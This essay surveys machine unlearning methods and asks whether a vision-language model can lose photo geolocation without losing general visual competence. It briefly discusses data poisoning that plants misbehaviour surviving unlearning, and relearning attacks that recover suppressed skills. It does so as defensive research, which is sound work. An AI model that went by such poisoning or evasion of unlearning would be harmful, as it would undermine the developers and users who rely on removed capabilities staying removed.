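# Can an AI model unlearn a diffuse visual skill, such as geolocation, without losing general competence?

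## What it means to unlearn a skill rather than a fact

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities, without training a new model from scratch. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015. Privacy law drove most of the early work, because European law lets people demand the deletion of their data, and a company that has already trained a model on that data needs a way to comply. Researchers have since used the same tools to try to remove broader things, such as artistic styles or knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon. Geolocation, the skill of working out where a photo was taken from what is visible in it, without metadata or image search, is a similarly broad target.

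Suppose the photo shows an ordinary street with no landmark. The road has a dashed yellow centre line, which makes the Americas more likely than Europe. The pharmacy has a sign in Spanish. Jacarandas, which do badly where winters are hard, grow along the kerb. The houses are low concrete boxes with water tanks on their flat roofs, and the short, sharp shadows show that the sun is high. No single cue identifies the city (jacarandas grow in Pretoria as well as Mexico City), but together they leave only a few plausible ones. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), a geolocation benchmark for language models, suggests that plants, climate and sun angle reveal latitude, while longitude leaves fewer visible traces, so that models with little evidence tend to pick a central, noncommittal value.

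Each of those cues also has other uses. The features that identify a jacaranda also help a model tell users what is growing in their garden, and reading a pharmacy sign takes the same ability as reading a menu. Geolocation is diffuse in the sense that it draws on many weak cues and much knowledge shared with other tasks, and no short list of facts or examples covers it.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests the unlearning of facts rather than skills. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, and fine-tuned language models on these pairs. One question, reprinted in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025), asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The model learned that fact from a few known sentences, hardly anything else depends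 on it, and anyone can ask the question again after unlearning. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models and adds that vision researchers have often removed whole classes or individual samples.

There is some direct evidence that more diffuse knowledge is harder to unlearn. *GONE* (2026) compared specific facts from Wikidata with commonsense relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations, and found the commonsense relations much harder to unlearn from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The method that removed most of them also broke the model's answers to other conceptual questions. The paper concludes that commonsense knowledge lies deeper in the weights, but this is a guess based on the model's behaviour. Even a commonsense relation can be written down in a sentence, unlike the look of a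 Mexican side street.

### How a vision-language model handles a photo

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its vision encoder turns the image into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what is in each part of the picture. A connector, often called a projector, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes the image vectors together with the user's question and writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) posed geolocation in this form, where the model receives a photo and an instruction and outputs a latitude and longitude.

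An unlearning method can act on any of these parts. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) groups existing methods by what they change. Some change all the weights, some only the vision encoder, and some selected layers, while others leave the weights alone and intervene as the model runs. The choice could matter a good deal for geolocation, because changing one part of the model can leave another as it was. The encoder processes the visual features of road paint and foliage, but the association between jacarandas, Spanish and Mexico City may well be stored in the language model.

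### The standard methods and their first targets

Most methods that change weights start from two collections of examples. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should go, and the retain set holds examples on which performance should stay. Training then minimises a combined loss:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. L_forget is low when the model does badly on the forget set, or at least differently from before, and L_retain is low when it still does well on the retain set. The number α sets how much L_retain counts relative to L_forget. Training can severely damage the model if α is near zero, and changes almost nothing if α is very large. The methods differ mainly in what they use for L_forget.

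Gradient ascent is the simplest choice. It reverses the steps of ordinary training to raise the model's prediction error on the forget set. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tried it on memorised 200-token passages and found that larger models could forget them with little damage to their other abilities. Forgetting many passages at once did damage those abilities, though forgetting them in successive chunks reduced the harm. Earlier work on image classifiers had mostly aimed to remove whole classes, such as cats or ships.

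Gradient difference adds the retain set, so that training raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Maini and colleagues used it as a baseline in their tests on invented authors and credit it to Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*. Liu and colleagues addressed a larger problem, in which an agent learns a complete task and must later forget it. But their exact solution requires saving extra models during learning, so it can't be used for a skill that a model has already picked up from across its training data.

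Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed on a toy classifier that the push stays about as strong after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted answer, so the weights keep drifting. In language models the end state is gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), replaces the forget loss with

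L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

where r is the probability that the current model gives the unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a positive constant. Differentiating this yields the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). That factor equals 1 at the start, when r = 1, and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely, so training eases off on examples that the model has already lost. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on a synthetic two-class problem and on TOFU. There it gave reasonable results with half of the data in the forget set, where older methods had struggled with a tenth.

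Representation misdirection (RMU) targets a model's internal activations, the vectors it computes on the way to an answer. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), fine-tuning pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and keeps those for retain-set text near their original values. Later papers credit RMU to Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which targeted hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. A whole domain like this is much closer to a skill than a single fact such as an author's birthday is. An earlier version of their method, which steered activations towards those of a novice, cut the Zephyr-7B model's score on biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's overall score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 1.5 points, but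 its scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target, fell steeply.

With locate-and-edit methods, researchers find where a model stores a fact and overwrite it there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took sentences such as one placing the Space Needle in Seattle and added noise to the subject's name until the model lost the answer. They then restored internal states one at a time and found that the decisive ones for recovering the answer were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Their editor, ROME, makes a small change (a rank-one update) to a single weight matrix so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, while other stored associations change as little as possible. They tested edits to single facts, and they list spatial knowledge among the things they did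 not investigate. The procedure also needs a named subject, which a street without a landmark does not provide.

All of these targets except hazardous knowledge can be listed in full. A forget set for geolocation can only be a sample of street photos with their coordinates, because the skill also works on streets nobody has photographed yet. Unlearning has to generalize from that sample to the whole skill without impairing others, such as plant recognition. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar problem with mathematics. Suppose a developer trains a model on solutions it had no right to use and later has to unlearn them. If the model then fails on those problems but still solves other hard ones, the data may still be influencing it. Likewise, unlearning may be incomplete in a VLM that can no longer locate the photos in the forget set but can still locate neighbouring ones.

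### Suppression, removal and the reference model

A model that stops naming places may have lost the skill or may only have stopped showing it. Suppression keeps a skill out of the model's outputs, but the model can still perform it. After removal, restoring the skill is as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. Residual capability is any part of the skill that a tester can still draw out. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, give the example of a model that will not name a thing when asked directly but still shows knowledge of it in indirect reasoning.

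Researchers define erasure differently, so a method can count as erasure under one definition but not another. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it. RMU and NPO meet that standard, although the paper grants that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. Yoon and colleagues class NPO and gradient ascent as suppression of outputs, methods like RMU as obfuscation, and fact editing as overwriting. The prompting test may be good enough for a model that people can reach only through a chat window, but it is too weak for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Those models require removal in the strict sense.

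Retraining is therefore the obvious check. In a relearning attack, a tester briefly trains the unlearned model further and measures how fast the lost skill returns. Lin and colleagues do this with samples from the same distribution as the forget set and, separately, with images from a different dataset, using the original model's answers as labels. Fast recovery alone proves little, since any capable VLM will learn something about places from a batch of labelled street photos. The more informative measure is how much faster the unlearned model learns than a model that started without the skill.

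That comparison requires a reference model, which is trained from the start without the target data. (Papers on NPO use the same phrase for the model before unlearning.) For TOFU, making a reference model takes little compute, because it only involves fine-tuning the same base model on just the remaining authors. Maini and colleagues then run a statistical test on the two models' answers about the forgotten authors, and unlearning counts as good when the test finds no significant difference. A reference model may get some answers right by inference or luck, so an unlearned model that scores zero has unlearned too much.

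For geolocation, it is hard even to define the reference model that unlearning should match. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest terms. Let D be the training data, S the examples in the forget set, and S_full all the examples in D that show the behaviour. Untraining S means matching a model trained on D without S. Unlearning the behaviour means matching a model trained on D without S_full. If the model never memorised the examples in S, untraining them requires no change, because a model trained without them would behave the same way. For example, a model trained without one photo of Mexico City would still recognise the city from the thousands that remain. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, while common usage covers both.

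For geolocation, S_full would have to include every example that taught the model what places look like, which is probably a large share of all captioned outdoor photos. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this, since it found location far easier to read from the internal vectors of models trained with text than from those of vision-only models. A model trained without those photos would also know less about trees and buildings. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that their definition may not apply to general capabilities such as edge detection, for which no natural S_full exists, and Tan and Gong leave the retrained model out of their scheme. Geolocation seems to fall between hazardous biology and edge detection in how clearly S_full can be defined, so experimenters have to use approximate references and say what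 they left out.

A model with no visual sense of place could still read a town's name off a shop sign and know from text it was trained on where the town is. Whoever orders the unlearning has to decide whether that counts as geolocation, and the decision changes the score that a perfect result would get.

Geolocation is simple to score because each guess is a pair of coordinates, and its error is the distance over the earth's surface to the true spot. A few guesses on the wrong continent barely change the median error. The share of photos placed within 1 km measures how often the model finds the right neighbourhood, which is close enough to worry the person who posted the photo. Reporting both helps because a model could lose nearly all of its hits within 1 km and still name the right city.

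Neither number measures collateral damage, the loss of abilities that unlearning was meant to leave alone. Maini and colleagues found such damage even with facts about invented authors. When they used gradient difference to unlearn a twentieth of their data, scores on the other invented authors dropped sharply, scores on real authors dropped less, and scores on general world facts hardly changed. They attributed this to entanglement, the degree to which the target and other knowledge share the same features or weights. Skills closely related to geolocation include reading signs, identifying plants and describing buildings, which a model needs for much of its ordinary work.

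To establish that a model has unlearned geolocation, researchers therefore have to show that it has lost the skill on new photos and under new prompts, as well as on the forget set, and that the skill doesn't return when someone retrains the model. They also have to measure which other abilities the model lost.

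## What theory says about removing a skill that shares its features

The classical definition of unlearning a forget set F compares the edited model with the reference model Θ_R. Training is partly random, so Θ_R has a distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if the edited model has the same distribution as Θ_R, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions is below a chosen tolerance.

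The definition works well when F is one person's medical records. It works poorly for geolocation, because removing a small F leaves the skill intact, and removing an F large enough to eliminate the skill also eliminates knowledge of trees and buildings. Under the definition, a perfectly unlearned model would have to lose that knowledge too, so the loss would count as success.

Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They call a skill a derived capability if training on F plausibly produced it and it extends beyond the examples in F. An unlearned model must lose such a skill to the extent that Θ_R lacks it, even if users want to keep it. In their clearest case, data poisoning, an attacker plants training examples to teach a model misbehaviour that extends beyond those examples. In experiments they cite, the misbehaviour often survived after researchers unlearned exactly the poisoned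 examples.

One practical objection is that measuring how much of a skill came from F requires training Θ_R, which is far too expensive for a large model. Yoon and colleagues reply that developers can use a stand-in, such as a smaller retrained model or the last checkpoint before F entered training, if they say what it stands in for. An earlier checkpoint works for data added late, but photos of places appear throughout the training of a vision encoder, and a checkpoint from before them would have little visual ability. Another objection is that Θ_R may not behave as anyone wants, since it may invent answers or give the forgotten ones from other sources. Yoon and colleagues treat this as a separate policy question. That seems right for a legal deletion request, but someone worried about strangers locating their holiday photos doesn't care which data taught the model to do it.

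Tan and Gong start from the knowledge instead of the data. In their scheme, a request names something the model should no longer know or be able to do. Anyone can make a request, and it comes without a retain set. The engineer then has to find suitable images. Tan and Gong admit that the scheme is vague, with no standard way to write a request, no natural boundary around a piece of knowledge, and no accepted measure of success. Yoon and colleagues illustrate the boundary problem by asking whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Tan and Gong also expect engineers to keep using data to carry out these requests, so sampling a whole skill remains difficult.

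For a diffuse skill, a request about knowledge still seems the better starting point, provided that it also lists the abilities to keep and specifies how precise a guess must be to count as geolocation. The theoretical question is then how much removing the skill would weaken the listed abilities.

### A linear example

Suppose a vision encoder turns each photo into a vector x, and a simple reader can find the location along one direction, given by the unit vector g. A second reader recognises trees along another unit vector, a. The cosine of the angle between them is c = g · a. To delete location, subtract the part of every photo's vector that lies along g:

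x′ = x − (g · x) g

The tree reader now receives a · x′ = a · x − c (g · x). If the features are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, the edit reduces the variance of the tree signal from 1 to 1 − c², a loss of 1% when the cosine c is 0.1, 9% when it is 0.3 and 49% when it is 0.7. Retraining the tree reader doesn't help, because the missing part is no longer in the vectors.

Small overlaps can still add up to a large loss, because a diffuse skill probably uses many directions. If those directions are perpendicular to each other, the losses from removing them sum. Removing ten such location directions, each with a cosine of only 0.3 with the tree direction, takes away 90% of the tree signal. Chance overlap does little harm, since removing ten random directions from a space of 768 dimensions, a common size for vision encoders, would take away about 1.3% of an unrelated task's signal on average.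 The loss therefore depends on the actual angles in trained models, which researchers have to measure.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Correlations between real features complicate removal. If a scene's brightness varies with latitude, deleting the direction that a latitude reader uses may leave brightness in place, and a new reader can estimate latitude from that.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solved this problem for linear readers. Let Z be the label to erase, such as the country where someone took the photo. They proved that the following statements are equivalent:

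- No linear predictor of Z does better than a constant guess, under any convex loss.
- Photos from every country have the same average vector.
- Every feature has zero covariance with every country label.

Their method, also called LEACE, is the smallest edit of its kind that makes these statements true:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector, and W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects onto the rescaled directions that vary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The edit subtracts only the part of the vector that lies along those directions. It is usually an oblique projection, and it preserves more of the original variation than the perpendicular projections earlier researchers used.

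The number of directions that erasure removes depends on how location is labelled. Erasing a label with k classes removes up to k − 1 directions, so erasing 200 countries could remove 199 of the 768 dimensions, about a quarter. Erasing latitude and longitude removes only two. But for continuous labels the guarantee covers only least-squares regression, so a linear classifier might still tell countries apart.

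In Belrose and colleagues' own tests, the damage from erasing a concept varied widely. When they erased gender from a language model's vectors for short biographies, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) are a better comparison for a diffuse skill, since a language model uses grammar almost everywhere. Erasing them from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, so the better method avoided much of the damage. Belrose and colleagues take the remaining damage as a sign of how heavily the model relies on grammar.

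None of this applies to a nonlinear reader. Suppose one feature is always 0 for photos from Chile and is +1 or −1 with equal chance for all others. Both groups average 0, so a linear reader can't use the feature to identify Chile, but a nonlinear reader can square it, which gives 0 for Chile and 1 for everywhere else. The language part of a VLM is a nonlinear reader, so even perfect linear erasure in the vision encoder wouldn't guarantee that the model could no longer locate a photo. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear reader without badly damaging the vectors is intractable unless the editor knows in detail how the data was generated.

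### Damage close to the forget set

Most unlearning methods change weights by gradient steps instead of deleting directions, but the squared overlap also appears there. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) compares unlearned models with retrained ones on individual examples and finds that the gap grows as an example gets closer to the forget set, an effect called localized collateral forgetting.

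Their simplest theorem is about linear regression. A model first fits all the data and then takes T steps of gradient ascent, with step size η, on a single deleted example x_f. For any retained example x_q, the expected squared error exceeds that of a retrained model by

⟨x_q, x_f⟩² · c(T, η, x_f) · σ² + a remainder of order 1/n

where σ² is the noise in the data and n is the number of examples. The factor c(T, η, x_f), which is unrelated to the cosine above, is the same for every retained example. Only the inner product ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ varies, and for vectors of unit length it is the cosine between the two examples. The proof follows the errors step by step. Each step multiplies the error on x_f by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², and it shifts the error on x_q by an amount proportional to the inner product. An example perpendicular to x_f doesn't move at all.

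Dolgova and Stich also analyse random labelling, where training gives the forget set arbitrary labels. The damage then depends on how much of x_q lies in the span of the forgotten examples. The usual precaution is to fine-tune on the retain set at the same time. In their linear model, using the whole retain set restores agreement with a retrained model on the retained examples, but a new example can still have a component in the forget span, where the error remains. A good score on the retain set may therefore be a poor guide to performance on similar photos outside it. For geolocation the problem could be broad, because a forget set of streets from all over the world would be similar to most outdoor photos.

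Dolgova and Stich's experiments fit the theory. After they unlearned the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits, accuracy fell most on the digits whose internal vectors were closest to those of 9. They then unlearned half of the couch images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. Gradient ascent left overall test accuracy at 69.6%, close to the 72.1% of a retrained model, but accuracy on couches in the test set was 31.0%, compared with 49.6% for the retrained model.

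Dolgova and Stich's remedy is to change the labels on the forget set. Ideally, each forgotten image would get the probabilities that a retrained model would assign to it, but those are unavailable. Instead, they train a small "teacher" network on the retained images closest to the forget set and use its predictions as soft labels, meaning probabilities spread over several classes. The main model then trains on the retain set with its true labels and on the forget set with the soft ones. Across four standard measures, the average gap to retraining was 2.4 points, against 6.6 for the next best method, and the process took about a seventh of the time. Accuracy on test couches was still 6.6 points too low, and random labelling happened to do better on that one measure. The choice of the teacher's training images also mattered. When they were random retained images, accuracy on the forgotten couches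 was 20.0%, far below the 47.4% of a retrained model.

This remedy would be awkward to apply to geolocation. The nearest neighbours of a street photo are other street photos, and a teacher trained on their captions would learn places again. Labelling the neighbours only for permitted tasks, such as naming the plants and describing the buildings, might avoid this. Dolgova and Stich tested fairly uniform forget sets and say that mixed ones may need several teachers.

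Another approach is to choose more carefully which weights to change. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) score each weight on both the forget set and the retain set, using the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. They subtract the retain score from the forget score and set negative results to zero. Then they reset the highest-scoring neurons, up to 30% of all weights, and retrain those neurons on the retain set. To check for local damage, they pair each forgotten image with the most similar retained image of the same class.

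Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, using a random eighth of the training images as the forget set. Scoring by the forget set alone left test accuracy 2.58 points below a retrained model, and accuracy on the similar retained images 0.31 points below. The best version of the subtraction reduced these gaps to 0.64 and 0.04 points. The advantage was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests, since four of the six versions that gave extra weight to the forget set did slightly worse than the baseline on the similar images. A version that divided the scores instead of subtracting them preserved accuracy on the similar images almost perfectly but forgot too little, which the researchers attribute partly to its avoiding neurons that both sets need. This failure is the relevant one for a diffuse skill, because if nearly every weight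 that helps to locate a photo also helps to describe it, a method that spares shared weights will leave most of the skill in place.

### The argument from description

There is also an argument that no method can completely remove geolocation from a model that keeps its full visual competence. Suppose a model has lost geolocation but can still describe any scene in full. Shown the street from the opening example, it reports the road paint, the Spanish sign, the jacarandas and the water tanks. Anyone who knows some geography can work out the rough location from that description, whether that is a person, a second model, or the same model answering a follow-up question about what it wrote.

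The argument proves that if the model still gives the same descriptions, no change to its weights can reduce the location information available to the user below what the best reader could infer from them. It doesn't show that the model itself must be able to infer the location, since unlearning might also have removed its knowledge of where jacarandas grow. Whoever requests the unlearning has to decide whether a description that lets a reader infer the location counts as geolocation, as with a town's name on a shop sign.

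A result by He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, makes the conflict exact in a simple case. Let W be a permitted yes-or-no fact, such as whether a sign is in Spanish, and Z a forbidden one, such as whether the photo is from Mexico. Let β be the share of Mexican photos with Spanish signs minus the share of other photos with them. He and colleagues measure leakage by the chance that a reader ranks a random Mexican photo above a random photo from elsewhere, where 0.5 is guessing. Somebody who knows only W can reach

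½ + |β| / 2

For example, if 90% of the Mexican photos and 10% of the others have Spanish signs, this limit, which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling, is 0.9. No reader of the photo's vector can exceed it if the vector contains no information about Z beyond what W provides.

They also prove that erasers like LEACE have the wrong objective here. Suppose Mexican photos have Spanish signs more often than other photos do, and an eraser gives both groups the same average vector. If the vectors still separate Spanish signs from other signs on average, that difference alone would give the Mexican photos a different average. Something else in the vectors must cancel it, and this distinguishes Mexican photos from other photos with signs in the same language. So the eraser must either destroy the linear signal for the sign's language or leave a linear trace of the country.

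In chest X-rays, where W was a collapsed lung and Z the presence of a chest tube, β was about 0.77. After editing with LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who saw only the edited vectors did worse than the diagnosis alone would allow. He and colleagues propose an alternative that removes only the differences in Z between cases with the same W. This restored most of the accuracy that a linear reader of the diagnosis had lost under LEACE, with little or no extra leakage about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The method does not hide what the permitted fact already reveals, but hiding the rest is probably the most that anyone can ask for with geolocation. Its guarantee again covers only linear readers and the data used to fit it.

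The argument from description is weaker in practice because descriptions can be coarse and incomplete. "A tree with purple flowers" narrows the location less than "a jacaranda", and descriptions leave out most of what makes a side street look Mexican. A developer could accept vaguer descriptions to reduce leakage, but the model would then be less useful to people who want to know the name of a tree in their garden.

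The precision of the request also matters. Suppose the model only has to lose the ability to place photos to within 1 km. The earth's land area equals that of about 47 million circles of that radius, so if photos were spread evenly over it, finding the right circle would take about 25 bits of information. Naming one of 200 countries takes fewer than 8. A description that reveals the country therefore still lacks most of the information needed to place the photo, and a model might lose fine geolocation but still give quite rich descriptions. Legible text is the exception, because a shop name and a phone number can identify the exact building.

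It is less clear whether current methods can remove precision alone. Tan and Gong tried something similar with dog breeds in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their best method cut accuracy on the chosen breeds from 93.4% to 2.0%, while accuracy on the broader groups those breeds belong to rose from 86.2% to 88.2%. But accuracy on other breeds fell from 65.6% to 54.6%, and on pet photos from a different dataset, the method removed only about a quarter of the model's accuracy on the target breeds. By analogy, a geolocation model might identify the country but not the city in the photos used for unlearning, yet still identify the city in photos from another source.

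### Making the skill slow to relearn

Even if the information has to stay in the features, a developer may be able to make it hard to use. Model immunization means training a model so that others can't easily fine-tune it for a harmful task but can fine-tune it for other tasks as before. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of this, and one of its example harmful tasks is recognising the country in a photo.

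They consider an attacker who keeps the feature extractor fixed and trains a linear classifier on top by gradient descent. How fast this works depends on the curvature of the loss, which is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. If w_t is the classifier after t steps and w* is the best possible one, then with a standard step size

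‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖w_0 − w*‖²

After 100 steps, the bound is below 0.003% of its starting value with κ = 10, but still about 90% with κ = 1,000. Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if, compared with the raw inputs, its features make κ much larger for the harmful task and no larger for the other task, and the model keeps its performance on the other task.

Whether a linear extractor θ can raise κ for one task and lower it for the other again depends on how much the tasks overlap. The curvature matrix is θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX summarises how a task's input features vary together. If the main directions of K are the same for both tasks and come in the same order of strength, no θ can do this. The more the two sets of directions differ, the more freedom there is to choose such a θ.

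Zheng and colleagues then tried the method on real networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, with Country211, a set of photos labelled by country, as the harmful task. In a ResNet18, an older type of image network, κ for countries rose 3.3-fold while κ for ImageNet fell to 0.4 of its former value, and ImageNet accuracy dropped from 68.2% to 65.0%. In a vision transformer, κ for countries rose 21-fold and ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.2%. These results are encouraging because recognising countries and recognising objects evidently don't overlap enough to make the method fail. But ImageNet mostly tests the naming of objects, and describing a street would overlap much more with recognising countries. In addition, Zheng and colleagues' plots of how fast an attacker learns are for recognising car models, not countries.

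A large κ doesn't guarantee slow learning either. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that the inequality is only an upper bound, so an attacker may progress much faster than it implies. They also derive lower bounds, which show that the slope of the harmful loss matters along with its curvature, and they train language models to have small slopes and large κ. When they added this to NPO and then retrained the model on hazardous biology for three epochs, its accuracy on biology questions stayed at 26%, about the level of guessing. With NPO alone, it rose from 26% to 51%. Longer fine-tuning weakened the protection in a separate test on harmful requests, where the share of harmful answers rose from 1% after 5 epochs to 50% after 50. Nguyen and colleagues say that the method slows such fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

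Immunization also complicates the relearning test for removal. In Zheng and colleagues' linear setting, an invertible θ loses no information, so an attacker can avoid the slowdown by first rescaling the features to equal variance, or by solving for the classifier directly instead of taking gradient steps. A tester who used only ordinary gradient descent might find that an immunized model relearns countries as slowly as a model that never learned them, and wrongly conclude that the skill was gone.

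## Where a model's knowledge of location sits

As the projection example showed, erasing location damages another skill more when the two share more of their directions. To find location inside trained models, researchers usually use a linear probe, a simple linear predictor that tests what information can be read from a model's internal vectors. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues fitted such probes to a wide range of general-purpose image models.

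They gave each model a photo, took one summary vector from every layer, and fitted a ridge regression, which finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the vector for one photo, and the matching row of Y is that photo's latitude and longitude. The constant λ sets the penalty on large weights, which makes the probe fit less noise. The score, R², is the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe explains on photos left out of the fitting. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the average coordinates scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

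The photos came from Flickr and a collection of landmark photos. Locatelli and colleagues sorted the Flickr photos by content into 40 clusters and drew 5,000 from each, with at most five from any one region, so that Europe and North America would dominate less. The table gives R² for some of these clusters and for the landmarks. DINOv2 and Web-SSL learned from images alone, while CLIP and LLaVA also learned from text.

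| Photos | DINOv2-giant | Web-SSL 7B | CLIP-large | LLaVA-1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Landmarks | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Signs | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Nature | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Food | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Flowers | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Objects | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Probes recover far more location information from photos of streets than from photos of flowers, which fits the idea that geolocation combines many weak cues. But all these scores measure coarse location. On landmarks, the median error for the better models was around 1,000 km, and in South America it was about 4,000 km or more. A probe can score 0.75 by putting photos in roughly the right part of the world, so these results don't show where a model stores the knowledge needed to place a photo within 1 km.

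Text seems to be a large part of why CLIP and LLaVA do better. To check whether the training images explained the difference, Locatelli and colleagues compared models trained on the same collection. On landmarks, among models with 300 million parameters, a text-trained model scored 0.70 and a vision-only model scored 0.26. But a vision-only model with 7 billion parameters reached 0.56. That result makes the reference model for geolocation even harder to define, because a developer could remove every place name from the captions and still get a model whose vectors contain a good deal of location information.

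The gap also narrowed with fine-tuning. When Locatelli and colleagues trained several models to identify which of 51 countries a landmark was in, CLIP-large reached 36% accuracy and DINOv2-giant 32%, a difference that could be chance with only about 400 test photos. The similar results support the earlier point that fast recovery in a relearning attack proves little by itself.

### How the prompt changes the result

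In vision-only models, R² rose with depth and was highest in the last layers. In VLMs, probes did well in the first layers of the language model, but their scores then levelled off or fell. In Gemma 3, some became negative. In these runs the models received a photo and no text.

Locatelli and colleagues then added a prompt asking for the photo's coordinates. Gemma's scores declined much less, LLaVA's rose through the language layers, and Qwen2.5-VL reached 0.88 on landmarks, up from about 0.75 without the prompt. Adding twenty random tokens instead brought no significant gain, but other questions about the place tended to help.

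A probe can therefore score negative in a late layer even though the model still has the information. The probes read only the vector at the last token, and the location was probably still present in the vectors for the image patches, where later layers can use it to answer a question. A Gemma model that had unlearned nothing could pass an unlearning test that probed only its late layers and gave it no prompt. A fair test has to prompt the model for the location and probe many layers.

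The high scores after a prompt, such as Qwen's 0.88, can't be credited to the vision encoder alone. By the last token, the model may already be computing its answer, which draws on information about places stored in its language part.

### Why a sufficient subset may not be worth deleting

The finding most relevant to unlearning is that a probe needs only a fraction of a vector's dimensions to predict location. Locatelli and colleagues ranked the dimensions of each model's vectors by the size of their probe weights, then fitted new probes to only the top-ranked ones. About 40% of the dimensions were enough for nearly the full score, and for Qwen2.5-VL the top 10% gave 90% of the full score. They conclude that a small subset of dimensions encodes location and suggest that this could help with editing models. If they are right, a developer could delete a tenth of the vector and leave the rest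 unchanged.

But the experiment shows only that those dimensions are sufficient for reading location. Deleting them removes the information only if no other dimensions carry it too. Suppose a vector has 2,000 dimensions, and each one equals the latitude, scaled to variance 1, plus its own independent noise with variance 20. The best linear reader of k dimensions then scores

R² = k / (k + 20)

All 2,000 dimensions together give a score of 0.99. Any 200 of them give 0.91, which is 92% of the full score and close to the result for Qwen. The other 1,800 still give 0.99, so deleting the 200 barely changes the score. Location is spread perfectly evenly across the dimensions in this example, but the top-10% test would still make it look concentrated.

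Real vectors are surely less uniform. Fitting a new probe to the dimensions outside the top group would test this, but neither the main text nor the appendices report one.

The appendices contain some hints that location isn't confined to a fixed set of dimensions. When Locatelli and colleagues repeated the landmark probe with other random seeds, about a fifth of the top half of the dimensions changed for the smaller Qwen model. The weights also depended on the kind of photo, with correlations between clusters of photos of about 0.6 in LLaVA and below 0.4 in the two Qwen models. Noise in the fitted weights explains some of this, but an eraser fitted to street photos might well miss some of what reveals where a photo of a beach or a plate of food was taken.

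Deleting single dimensions is also a poor test because a model can store location along directions that combine many of them. A better test would erase those directions with a method such as LEACE, then fit new probes, including nonlinear ones, on new photos. New photos are needed because, as He and colleagues point out, a linear probe is guaranteed to score at chance on the data used to fit the eraser. Locatelli and colleagues found that small nonlinear probes did not significantly outperform linear ones on the intact models, but they might after an erasure that targets only what linear probes can detect.

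### Moving a pyramid to Rome

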